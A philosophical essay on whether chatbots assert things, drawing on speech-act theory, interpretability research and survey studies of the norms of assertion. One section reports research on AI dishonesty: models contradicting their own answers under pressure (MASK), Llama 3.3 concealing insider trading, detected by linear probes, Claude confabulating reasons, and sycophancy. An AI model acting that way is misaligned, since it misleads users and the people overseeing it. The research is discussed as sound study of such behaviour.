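Grice didn't regard intentions as especially hidden. He denied that he was filling our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and thought that speakers rarely plan explicitly what to convey. We normally assume that speakers mean what people generally mean by their words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. If we are still in doubt, we look at the context, as when we infer that a man shouting for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

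But when we use this method, we assume that the speaker intends something and try to work out what. We can infer from the fire which kind of pump the man wants, but we couldn't infer what a parrot wanted if it had shouted the same thing. Users who apply the method to a chatbot may correctly identify what a person would have meant by its words without having any evidence that the chatbot meant it.

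The signs people rely on to judge a speaker's intentions are also less informative in a chatbot. Fluent, relevant answers from a clerk are good evidence of intention, partly because we know of few other ways a person could come to give them. A language model learns to produce such answers from a vast amount of human writing. If users would react the same way to a chatbot with intentions and one without, their reactions are no evidence of which one they are using. Nobody has shown that users can tell the difference, and this would be hard to test because researchers would first need chatbots that indisputably had or lacked intentions.

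This is a good reason to distrust such surveys for now, but it does not show that no survey could ever reveal a speaker's state of mind.

### An interpreter who has seen everything

Some philosophers would reject the second premise, at least as it stands. Interpretationists hold that what someone believes depends partly on how a good interpreter would make sense of their behaviour. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and the meaning of her words together, by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. He thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about her beliefs this way.

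Daniel Dennett holds that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can often predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen. We could also suppose that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we would learn nothing new about the lectern.

Even if belief depends on interpretation, a survey of users may not settle what chatbots believe, because users are not the ideal interpreter Davidson describes. Ana has seen only one answer about a museum's closing time. A fully informed interpreter would also know how the chatbot answers when someone asks in French, rewords the question, pretends to work at the museum or objects that the answer is wrong. If the chatbot told Ana "six" but would have said "five" to anyone who sounded doubtful, the interpreter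 might conclude that it has no belief about the closing time, even if every user surveyed said it had one.

Combining many users' opinions doesn't produce an ideal interpreter either. A thousand people who have each seen one conversation may all overlook a pattern that appears only when somebody compares the conversations. A researcher who compared them would be much closer to Davidson's interpreter than any of the users. The researcher would mostly need the chatbot's side of the conversations, not the users' opinions of it.

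Dennett's view doesn't make belief a matter of popular opinion either. He thought the patterns we pick out by ascribing beliefs are really in the behaviour, and that an observer who didn't use the idea of belief would miss them. So everyone can fail to notice a pattern that exists, and a majority can see one that doesn't.

In a 1990 paper on Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation, Davidson also argued that an interrogator who sees only the words can't establish that the machine means anything by them, because meaning depends on how words are connected with things in the world. Most chatbot users are in roughly the interrogator's position.

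Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) make a stronger case for relying on users, which Millière and Buckner summarise. In everyday life, we easily and reliably identify acts such as answering a question. We consistently say that chatbots answer questions, and we mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us strong initial justification for believing that chatbots do answer. Since answering makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, we are also justified in ascribing those to chatbots.

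Surveys could test part of this argument by asking whether people consistently describe chatbots in this way and whether they mean it literally. The argument also depends on the practice being reliable when people apply it to chatbots. The practice developed among humans, who almost always intend to answer when they give an apt answer. The dispute is about whether chatbots give apt answers without intending to answer. Later evidence can also overturn an initial justification. If we learned that a system had copied its answer from a list, we would stop inferring that it had beliefs just because it seemed to answer.

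People could also help test Dennett's criterion by predicting a chatbot's replies. Researchers could ask one group to work out what the chatbot believes and wants, and another to rely on what usually follows such questions in human writing. If the first group's predictions were much more accurate over a wide range of conversations, that would be evidence that the chatbot has beliefs in Dennett's sense, regardless of the participants' opinions about its mind.

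### Behaviour under pressure

One way to apply Williams's condition is to look for cases in which a chatbot says something that doesn't match its settled view. Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a test of this kind, the MASK benchmark. They first asked a model about a fact in several neutral ways to see whether it gave a consistent answer. They then pressured it to answer differently, for instance by telling it to defend a company's reputation. Leading models of the time often contradicted the answers they had given without pressure. Larger models were more accurate about the facts but weren't more honest.

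The clerk who wants to go home early also gives one answer when nothing is at stake and a different one when she has a reason to. But a model whose job is to defend a company might be playing a part, like the actor in the theatre. To tell whether the model is more like the clerk or the actor, researchers would have to vary its instructions and see whether it still misstates the facts when no instruction resembles a role.

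Consistency matters too. A system that gives a different closing time whenever someone rewords the question doesn't seem to have a belief that its answers reflect. Millière and Buckner report that such instability is one reason some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs, even though they accept that the models represent facts about the world.

Behaviour alone can mislead, because a model may have learned it from people who had the mental states that assertion requires. For example, competent speakers avoid saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining". *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on language models, discusses this puzzle, which is known as Moore's paradox. A model that also avoids such sentences may do so because they were rare in the human writing it was trained on.

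### Finding a belief inside a model

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Millière and Buckner set out two tests. A pattern of internal activity passes the information test if it reliably carries information about a feature of the world. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict the feature from the activity. The pattern passes the use test if the model relies on it, which researchers check by altering the pattern and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

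Suppose a museum closes at five and a chatbot writes "six". If researchers used a probe and found that the chatbot's internal pattern for the closing time also stood for six, the chatbot would seem to have made an honest mistake. If the pattern stood for five, the answer would look more like a slip or a lie. Researchers could then change the pattern and see whether the answer changed.

Early experiments on whether models represent truth gave mixed results. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could use probes of a model's internal activity to tell whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes could do worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so the probes had probably learned something that was only correlated with truth. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark used more carefully chosen statements and found patterns in two early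 Llama models that passed a version of the use test. By changing these patterns, they could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Later work has come closer to detecting the difference between honest and dishonest statements. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple examples and applied it to situations in which Llama 3.3 behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. When they set the probe to raise a false alarm in 1% of ordinary chats, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. This suggests that the model's internal state often differs between honest and dishonest answers, which is the kind of difference Williams's view would lead us to look for. It doesn't show that the model decides between them, and the probe may partly be detecting that a conversation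 is about deceit.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should track the truth and be consistent with the model's other such states, the same method should be able to read it across different topics, and the model should use it in producing its answers. They argued in 2024 that existing methods didn't meet this standard. They think a state can satisfy the conditions to different degrees.

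A model's confidence is even harder to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that none of the three usual methods is reliable. If we ask the model how confident it is, its reply is partly random. If we ask it the same question many times and count the answers, the count depends on settings that the user controls. The third method uses the probability that the model gives to its next words, which isn't the same as confidence in a claim. Suppose a model asked for a closing time gives "six" a probability of 40%, "6 pm" 35%, "18:00" 15% and "five" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, but the three wordings that mean 6 pm have a combined probability of 90%.

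### Did it mean to say that?

Evidence of belief-like states wouldn't be enough for Grice or Searle, who also require intentions. In 2023, Todd and colleagues found patterns that make a model carry out a particular task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Williams and Bayne think these patterns may play part of the role of intentions, because they guide what the model does.

A 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic addressed the question more directly. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a reply by Claude and then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually treated the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the idea of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the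 words in the conversation.

We would expect something similar of a speaker who knows what she meant to say. The experiment also shows that Claude could be wrong about what it meant to say, because Lindsey had put the idea there. Either way, meaning to produce a word is much simpler than meaning to inform somebody. To identify an intention of Grice's kind, researchers would have to find a state that represents what the user believes, show that the model acts in order to change that belief, and show that it relies on the user recognising that aim. They would also have to repeat the work on newer models, because developers have replaced the models in all these experiments with more capable ones.

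Stone and Stojnić doubt that today's chatbots have such intentions. They argue that even if we could ascribe some intentions to a system that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal, it would be hard to show that these had the specific content Grice requires. They mention a sycophantic system, which might choose an answer because the user will like it. Flattery can still be assertion, since a courtier who flatters a king by calling him wise asserts that he is wise. But the courtier wins favour by getting the king to believe this, or at least to believe that the courtier thinks it. A chatbot might have learned which words earn approval without any such plan. Stone and Stojnić add that the newest engineering makes it harder to tell whether a system has these intentions, because it obscures how the system chooses its outputs.

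### "Zoo!"

If someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "Zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says so in a full sentence. But she may not fully understand what she is saying, and children under three may be unable to think about other people's beliefs as Grice's conditions require.

Williams and Bayne conclude that the ability to assert develops gradually, like the ability to walk. A child who takes a few unsteady steps is more than a crawler but not yet fully a walker. Similarly, they place proto-asserters between full asserters and things that don't assert at all.

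Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters because they have states somewhat like beliefs and a partial grasp of many concepts, and their behaviour largely conforms to the norms of assertion. However, losing credibility may not be bad for chatbots in the way that Butlin and Viebahn require. Williams and Bayne don't think chatbots are proto-asserters in the same way as toddlers. A chatbot can explain and defend what it has written far better than a two-year-old can. They leave open which of the two is closer to full assertion, but think it is plausibly the toddler.

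The self-cleaning thermometer also shares a couple of features with asserters, but it would be absurd to call it a proto-asserter for that reason. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks most of the other features, since it can't defend its readings, switch from stating to asking, or understand anything. They think that if someone added these abilities one by one, calling it a proto-asserter would gradually seem less absurd.

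Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts, and hold that a speaker either asserts or doesn't, as with promising and betting. Williams and Bayne have a good answer in the case of children, because it is hard to believe that a child first becomes able to assert on a particular day. But even if an ability develops gradually, having some of its parts doesn't always amount to partly having the ability. A forged museum ticket may have the right date, price and logo, but it isn't partly valid. If an intention to inform is as essential to assertion as the museum's authorisation is to a ticket, a chatbot without that intention isn't partly asserting, however many other features of assertion are present. Proto-assertion is therefore most plausible if chatbots have something that is partly an intention, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for belief-like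 states.

### A yes-or-no question about a matter of degree

Suppose Williams and Bayne are right, and researchers ask users whether a chatbot asserted that the museum closes at six, allowing only "yes" or "no". Neither answer would be quite correct, so each participant would have to decide how close to full assertion is close enough for a "yes".

On a hypothetical scale of assertion, the parrot scores 0, the chatbot 5 and the clerk 10. If 70% of participants say "yes" to anything that scores at least 4, and the rest require at least 8, then 70% will say that the chatbot asserted. If the researchers ask instead whether it "really" asserted, some participants will probably become stricter, and the figure might fall to 30%. The chatbot's score is 5 in both surveys, so neither percentage measures it.

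An even split would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that most people find the case borderline and answer almost at random. It could also mean that half of them are sure that chatbots assert and half are sure that they don't. Researchers could distinguish these by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If everyone had been answering as if by tossing a coin, about half would give the same answer both times, since

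0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

If users were firmly divided into two camps, nearly all of them would give the same answer when asked again. This division would not refute Williams and Bayne, because people can be sure about a borderline case and still draw the line in different places.

Researchers would do better to let participants answer "partly", and to ask them about the clerk, a toddler, a parrot and a station announcement as well as the chatbot. They could also ask separately whether each of these understood the words, meant to inform anyone and could defend what it said. The answers would show which features people look for when they call something an assertion, and whether they treat any of them as essential.

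## Do survey answers reveal what assertion is?

If most people in such a survey said that the clerk had claimed something and the parrot hadn't, we would learn how they use the word "claimed". Experimental philosophers, who investigate philosophical questions with surveys and experiments, think we could also learn something about claiming itself.

The main reason to think survey answers can reveal what assertion is comes from Turri's *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*. People who are skilled at a practice can usually recognise what its rules allow, so their judgements are evidence of what the rules are. Linguists rely on similar judgements to study grammar. Most English speakers can hear that "a wooden old door" sounds wrong but couldn't explain why. People also make and hear assertions all day, so they may be able to tell an assertion from a microphone test without being able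 to define either.

Applied to assertion, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Assertion" names an ordinary concept that competent speakers share.
2. Competent speakers usually apply their concepts correctly in clear cases.
3. Therefore, patterns in their judgements about clear cases are evidence of what an assertion requires.

Researchers have tried this method most thoroughly on the related question of when it is acceptable to assert something. Philosophers have proposed four main rules, on which a clerk may assert that the museum closes at six only if:

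- she knows that it does (the knowledge rule);
- it does (the truth rule);
- she believes that it does and has good reason to (the justified-belief rule);
- she believes that it does (the belief rule).

The rules differ on unlucky falsehoods. If the clerk reads a misprinted closing time off an official timetable, the knowledge and truth rules forbid her from stating it, and the other two allow it.

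### Maria's watch

Turri tested such a case in 2013. Maria owns too many watches to remember, so she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others read that it was wrong. All of them then said whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

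*Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) describes a survey about Maria, who is asked whether she has a particular item and whose inventory lists one. When the inventory was wrong, over 80% of participants said that she should not say she has one, compared with 3% when it was right. Maria had the same evidence in both versions, so the answers seemed to depend on whether her claim was true. It made little difference whether the person asking was an idly curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor. When participants could choose Maria's words, their most common suggestion for the version with the wrong inventory was that she say she "probably" has one.

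Turri and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge from truth. In one story, the health department has wrongly declared the water at a beach unsafe. Alicia examines the water, and participants read either that she thinks, is certain, or knows that it is safe. Only those who read that she "knows" tended to agree that she should tell other people.

The water is safe in all three versions, so the truth rule can't explain the difference, but the justified-belief rule might. Looking at water is a poor way to find out whether it is safe, and the word "knows" suggests that Alicia had better grounds than the water's appearance.

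### A stopped clock and a stolen Buick

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer reported four experiments that pointed the other way. In the first, 337 people read about June, who is at a station when a friend on the phone asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5.30. In different versions, the clock works, has stopped but happens to be right, or has stopped and is wrong. Some participants said whether June "should say" that it is 5.30, and others said whether it was "permitted" or "appropriate" for her to say so.

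When the clock was wrong, 65% of respondents thought June should say it was 5.30, and 85% thought it was permitted or appropriate for her to say so. Almost none believed it really was 5.30. When the clock was right by luck, over 90% approved of her statement however the question was worded, although only about a third thought she knew the time.

Belief alone was not enough for most participants to approve of an answer. In another experiment, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had read this on the departures monitor, 93% approved of his answer, compared with 16% when he had only a hunch, though 85% agreed in the hunch case that he believed what he said.

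Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, repeated the airport story in three languages, along with a story about Bob. Bob's friend Jill has driven an American car for years, and he doesn't know that she now has a German one. The two studies recruited 1,091 people in all.

| Participants who approved of the statement | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
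| Bob says that Jill drives an American car, which is false | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Carlos names the gate after reading the monitor | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Carlos names the gate on a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

These results favour the justified-belief rule. They also leave a puzzle, because most people gave opposite verdicts on Bob and Maria even though both have good evidence for something false.

### Two meanings of "should"

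The word "should" can express a rule, as in "you should keep your promises", or advice about reaching a goal, as in "you should take the earlier train". Maria wants to tell her guest the truth. A participant could therefore have said she shouldn't mention the watch because doing so would defeat her purpose, even if it broke no rule.

Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann checked for this in 2021 by rerunning the watch experiment. Graham recounts that 180 of 202 participants said Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. Marsili and Wiegmann asked half of the 180 to choose between two explanations. Of that half, about 64% said Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth but might not violate a rule, and 35% said she would also violate a rule.

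They then changed the story so that Maria had already answered the guest, so it was too late for advice. Now 82% agreed that she *should have told* the guest that she has the watch. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel had found a similar reversal when they asked whether Maria was "permitted" to say it, but they had also changed the tense.

The ambiguity of "should" doesn't explain everything. Bob and June had not yet spoken either when participants judged what they "should" say, and most participants approved. One possible reason is that the stories stress what Bob and June don't know. June's clock has stopped "unbeknownst to June", and Bob "is not aware" of Jill's new car. The story about Maria contains no such phrase. Readers may therefore have found it easier to take Bob's or June's point of view, though this is only a guess.

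In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri makes a related criticism of the 2018 experiments. Kneer asked participants whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car, and they answered "yes" or "no". But when asked whether Bob knew it, they had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes". Turri argues that the plain options let people answer from Bob's point of view, whereas the contrasting ones make them separate how things are from how they seem to Bob.

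To test this, Turri gave some participants plain options for both questions and others contrasting options for both. The analysis covered 185 people who had correctly answered whether Jill drives an American car. In the false version, 93% of those given plain options said that Bob "should" make the statement, but 22% of those given contrasting options chose "actually should" over "only thinks he should". The share who attributed knowledge to him was 60% with plain options and 2% with contrasting ones.

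Strangely, 60% said Bob "knows" something they had all recognised as false. They were probably describing how things seemed to him, and some of the 93% may have been doing the same.

Turri accuses Kneer of comparing the plain figure for "should" with the contrasting figure for "knows", which gives a gap of 93 − 2 = 91 percentage points. The gap is 93 − 60 = 33 points when both figures are plain, and 22 − 2 = 20 points when both are contrasting. The mismatch therefore exaggerated the difference between what people think Bob should say and what they think he knows, but did not create it.

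Turri's contrasting options are not neutral either. "Only thinks he should" encourages participants to correct Bob with facts he doesn't have, as they would if they were advising him on how to tell the truth. In every row of this table, the speaker has good evidence for something false, yet the results vary greatly depending on the question.

| Study | Question | Approved of the statement |
|---|---|---|
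| Marsili and Wiegmann | Should Maria tell her guest? | 11% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Should Maria have told her guest, as she did? | 82% |
| Kneer | Should June say it? | 65% |
| Kneer | Is it permitted or appropriate for June to say it? | 85% |
| Turri | "Should" Bob say it, or "should not"? | 93% |
| Turri | "Actually should" Bob say it, or does he "only think he should"? | 22% |

### Permitted or only excused?

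Timothy Williamson, who proposed the knowledge rule, can accept that people don't condemn unlucky falsehoods. On his view, the speaker has broken the rule but has a good excuse, and participants may confuse an excusable statement with a permitted one.

People do sometimes make this mistake. Turri and Peter Blouw described a driver, Doreen, whose faulty speedometer shows 55 miles per hour, the speed limit, when she is actually doing 65. About half of the participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect. When they had the option of saying that she broke the rule unintentionally, well over 90% chose it.

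In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili doubt that this explains the judgements about assertion. Well over half of the participants in the later studies approved of unlucky falsehoods. Many also said that the speaker *should* make the statement, and people don't usually recommend what they merely excuse, just as nobody would advise Doreen to drive at 65.

Marsili and Wiegmann tested the excuse explanation directly. Of the 155 participants who had approved of Maria's statement, 139 said that she hadn't violated the rules of conversation, because she had the best reasons to believe what she said. Almost nobody chose the alternative, but its wording was awkward. As Graham reproduces it, participants who agreed that Maria should have told her guest about the watch had to add "because she violated the rules of conversation", which doesn't explain why she should have.

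A later version had clearer options. In that one, 76% said that Maria's statement was permissible. Of these, 74% thought that she had done the right thing by answering on her evidence, and 26% that she had a responsibility to say the truth but was excusable. Since

0.76 × 0.74 ≈ 0.56

about 56% of all the participants thought that she had done the right thing. That is still a majority, but a much smaller one than the earlier figures suggest.

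Studies of reputation avoid some of these wording problems. Kneer and Marsili describe experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) in which speakers made confident statements. Speakers with good evidence kept their reputation even when they turned out to be wrong, while those with poor evidence lost some credibility even when they turned out to be right.

### What the surveys settled

The clearest finding is that people expect speakers to have reasons for what they say. In every country Kneer surveyed, large majorities disapproved of Carlos for presenting a hunch as fact. A theory that sincere belief is enough to make an assertion acceptable would have to explain away this disapproval.

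The dispute over whether assertion requires knowledge or only justified belief is less clear-cut than it first appeared. Turri regards knowledge as a central norm that allows exceptions, and credits Kneer with initial evidence that what people should assert differs from what they may assert. Graham suggests that the best assertions express knowledge, but that permissible ones need only good reasons. Turri defended much the same view in 2014 and later gave it up. Graham's suggestion would explain why participants were stricter when they seemed to be thinking about Maria's aims than when they were thinking about what she was allowed to say.

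How far the rule varies is still an open question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Assertions Really Adhere Strictly to Norms?*, gave 562 people in China a version of the airport story. 58% thought the speaker could name the gate if he had good evidence about it, and 9% thought he could if he had only a feeling. In versions where he thought the gate was dangerous, 90% thought he could say so if he had good evidence, and 55% thought he could even if he had only a premonition.

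Zhang and colleagues conclude that people follow a looser norm for threatening information. But "There's danger at Gate 24" is also a warning, and an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one. Participants may have applied a rule for warnings rather than a weaker rule for assertions.

None of these surveys asked what makes a sentence an assertion. Every speaker was a person giving a straight answer, so participants didn't have to decide whether June had asserted the time. Williams and Bayne describe a view on which the rule makes an utterance an assertion. Even on that view, the rule must first apply to the utterance, and none of the surveys tested whether it applies to a chatbot's utterances.

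The rule people enforce may also differ from the rule that defines the practice. Graham draws an analogy with the rules against contact in professional basketball, which referees rarely enforce. Someone who inferred the rules only from the fouls referees call would get them slightly wrong.

### Objections to asking the public

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that surveys collect the wrong kind of answer. He thinks that when philosophers say what a concept requires, they are predicting what competent speakers would say if they reflected carefully and let only the meaning of the words guide them. Surveys mostly record first reactions, which may come from haste or a misreading of the question. Kauppinen would rather have philosophers discuss cases with people.

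The story about Maria supports his worry, since many participants who seemed to be reporting a rule were probably thinking about her goals. But Marsili and Wiegmann discovered this by asking another survey question. Follow-up questions can partly replace a conversation, with less risk that a philosopher will persuade participants to adopt the philosopher's own view. Kauppinen's standard also needs limits, because a philosopher who could dismiss any unwelcome answer as insufficiently reflective would never have to give up a theory.

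Williamson objects that philosophers are better judges of imaginary cases than the public. Law students learn to apply rules to unfamiliar facts, and he thinks philosophers acquire a comparable skill. On this view, surveying the public about such cases is like trying to settle a question in physics by polling people who have never studied it.

The claim that philosophers have this skill also needs testing. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people. Those dilemmas weren't about assertion, so the result is only indirect evidence. Philosophers also disagree with one another about unlucky falsehoods, so deferring to them would not tell us which of them to believe. And the comparison with physics is misleading, because ordinary speakers make assertions every day, while the behavior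 of electrons doesn't depend on what speakers do.

Williamson's objection is stronger for chatbots, because the argument for using surveys relies on people's competence in clear cases, and chatbots are not a clear case. People's judgements about clerks, actors and microphone tests are therefore better evidence of what assertion requires than their judgements about chatbots.

Herman Cappelen (2012) and Max Deutsch (2015) question whether philosophers rely on intuitive verdicts at all. In their view, philosophers support their claims about cases with arguments. For example, someone who denies that the microphone tester has asserted anything can point out that the tester isn't vouching for the sentence or trying to inform anyone. Whether that is a good argument doesn't depend on how many people share the verdict.

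This is a useful corrective, since a percentage can't replace an argument. But the argument about the microphone depends on the premise that vouching or informing matters to assertion, and that premise needs support. One reason to accept it is that people hold a clerk to what she says at her desk but not to what she says when she tests a microphone. Researchers can check whether people do this, so surveys could support a premise of an argument even if philosophers never treated a bare intuition as evidence.

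In a 2017 book, Edouard Machery is more sceptical than Turri about thought experiments but more enthusiastic about studying concepts. He thinks judgements about unusual cases can't reveal the nature of things such as knowledge, because they vary too much with people's backgrounds and with how the cases are presented. But he thinks experiments are a good way to study concepts, which he takes to be roughly the information that comes to mind by default when someone thinks about a thing.

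On this view, a survey might show that people assume by default that anyone who answers a question means to inform them, but it would not show that assertion has only the features people associate with it.

### Did the robot know, or "know"?

Surveys about machines are also hard to interpret because someone who says that a chatbot "claimed" something may not mean it literally, just as someone who says that a car "doesn't want to start" isn't attributing desires to it.

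Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people speak literally when they say that a robot knows something. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee for some participants, a company for others, and for the rest a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Some read that Jarvis knew about the pollution and others that Jarvis didn't. The analysis covered 513 people.

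Participants then rated how far they agreed with four statements, all shown on one screen:

- Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis "knew" that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis had information that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis was aware that the groundwater would be polluted.

Stuart and Kneer reasoned that people speaking metaphorically would prefer "knew" in scare quotes, or the more cautious "had information", to plain "knew" when describing the robot. The pattern of ratings did not differ significantly among the human, the company and the robot (p = .390), so they concluded that participants did attribute knowledge to the robot.

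In the paper on the lying hotel robot, Kneer says of this result that when people were offered a metaphorical version, "most people refused". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because participants rated the four statements separately and could agree with all of them. The study also doesn't report how many individuals preferred plain "knew".

A more serious problem is that participants may not have understood the quotation marks as Stuart and Kneer intended. If "knew" in quotation marks meant "didn't really know", people should have rejected it for the human employee who knew about the pollution. But the wording had only a small effect overall, and that effect was not detectably different for the human, so participants apparently agreed about as much that he "knew" as that he knew. If they didn't treat the two wordings as different in his case, the test can't show that they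 mean "knew" literally when they apply it to a robot.

Participants had also read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", so those who then agreed that the robot knew may have been repeating the story. Kneer's participants may have done the same after reading what the hotel robot "thinks".

Even if a better test ruled out metaphor, participants might be using words in extended senses that are still literal. A computer literally has a memory, but people who say so don't mean that it remembers past experiences. A company may literally know that its product is dangerous, without any experience of knowing, if the right employees know it and have reported it. Participants treated the company much like the human, which may mean that they used "knew" in a sense broad enough for all three. They might likewise say literally that a chatbot "claimed" something, in a sense that requires no intention to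 inform anyone.

One way to detect a weaker sense of "knew" is to see what people infer from it. When harm occurred, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, even if the robot had known about the pollution. A robot's knowledge could have had less moral weight for them. But Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may have been looking for a responsible human, so the result doesn't show that "knew" had a different meaning.

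### Is "assert" an ordinary word?

The argument for using surveys began from the premise that "assertion" names an ordinary concept, but philosophers use "assert" more broadly than most people do. In everyday English, asserting something often means saying it forcefully, perhaps against opposition. A visitor who asked the clerk for the closing time probably wouldn't tell a friend, "She asserted that the museum closes at six." If a survey asked whether a chatbot had asserted the closing time, some people might say no because it hadn't been emphatic.

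The problem also arises in German. Frege's term for assertoric force comes from *behaupten*, which in everyday use often suggests that the speaker's statement is open to doubt.

In surveys about the rule of assertion, participants judge what Maria should "tell" her guest or what June may "say", rather than what either may "assert". This works well enough for Maria and June, who are clearly giving sincere answers, but less well for chatbots, where the choice of verb may decide the result.

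| Verb | Also applies to some things that aren't assertions | Doesn't fit some assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Say | An actor's line, a parrot's squawk, the time on a clock | Few |
| Tell | A fuel gauge that tells a driver how much is left | A statement that nobody hears |
| Claim | A label that "claims" the juice is fresh | A routine statement that nobody doubts |
| Lie | Perhaps deceit without assertion | Every honest statement |

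People are therefore most likely to agree that a chatbot "says" things, and their agreement is the least informative. "Claim" comes closer to what philosophers mean by assertion, but someone may choose it for a chatbot because they distrust the answer. As with the hotel robot, people may call something a lie without treating it as an assertion. A survey about lying also can't show how they regard honest answers.

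Cappelen goes further in his 2011 paper *Against Assertion*, arguing that assertion is largely an invention of philosophers. People say things, and different norms apply to what they say in different settings, but he thinks we gain nothing by singling out some sayings as assertions. If he is right, no survey can reveal the conditions for assertion, because there is no such category for people's judgements to reflect.

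But whatever verbs visitors use, they hold the clerk, and not the actor, responsible for getting the closing time right. People may have drawn this distinction before philosophers introduced a technical term for it. Researchers can study it by comparing several verbs and by asking whether it would be fair to complain if the answer were wrong. If people said that a chatbot had "told" them the closing time and "claimed" that it was six, but also that there was nobody to complain to, those verbs would be weak evidence that they regarded its answer as they regard the clerk's.

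## Could most users be mistaken?

Suppose a better survey removed these doubts. Most users say that the chatbot told them the closing time, that it claimed the museum closes at six, and that they could fairly hold this against it if they found the doors shut at half past five. Someone who denies that chatbots assert could accept every one of these answers and reply that most users are wrong. This is an error theory, on which people who treat chatbot outputs as assertions are systematically mistaken. It even needs the survey result as a premise:

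1. An utterance is an assertion only if it meets a certain condition.
2. Chatbot outputs do not meet that condition.
3. Most users take many chatbot outputs to be assertions.
4. Therefore, most users are mistaken about those outputs.

The condition might be intending to inform somebody, being able to hold beliefs, or having something to lose. Philosophers can disagree about which it is and still agree on the conclusion.

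The third premise is easy to overlook. A user who relies on an answer as she would on a clock doesn't make this mistake. Existing studies don't show how many users are like her, so even if the first two premises are true, the error may be less common than error theorists suppose.

### What an error theory owes

The best-known error theory is about morality. In 1977 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people who call cruelty wrong are claiming that its wrongness has objective authority over what we should do, and that nothing has such authority. He concluded that ordinary moral claims are false, even when they are sincere. He thought that people make this mistake because they project their attitudes onto the things that arouse them, and that moral talk survives because we need a shared morality to live together.

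An error theory about chatbots is more modest than Mackie's about morality. Mackie thought that nothing has the authority people attribute to wrongness, whereas an error theorist about chatbots grants that human clerks make assertions. On this view, users have a sound concept of assertion but wrongly apply it to chatbots. The error theorist must still explain why so many competent speakers make this mistake and why they get on so well despite it. Williams and Bayne complain that philosophers who reject chatbot assertion, including Butlin and Viebahn, have not explained why chatbots seem to make assertions.

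People can act successfully on a false belief. Sailors crossed oceans by the stars while believing that the stars revolved around the earth. The mistake did no harm because their tables still gave the right positions. An error theorist needs to identify what plays the role of those tables when Ana gets to the museum on time even though, on this theory, nobody has told her when it closes.

### The ant and the bat

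Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend an unusually sweeping version of the view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a chatbot's sentences don't even have meanings. If so, the chatbot cannot have asserted that the museum closes at six, because the words on Ana's screen don't mean anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that Sita has said something false. What she said depends partly on what she intended, so if her listeners were surveyed, they would all give the same wrong interpretation.

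They then extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could have endless meanings, so something has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so we need to know which dialect the speaker is using. Speakers don't need to think about this. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and that one of those concepts explains why she said "bat".

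Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these undemanding intentions. A model breaks text into numbered fragments, which often don't match words, and training teaches it which fragments tend to follow which. They also say the model represents "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant.

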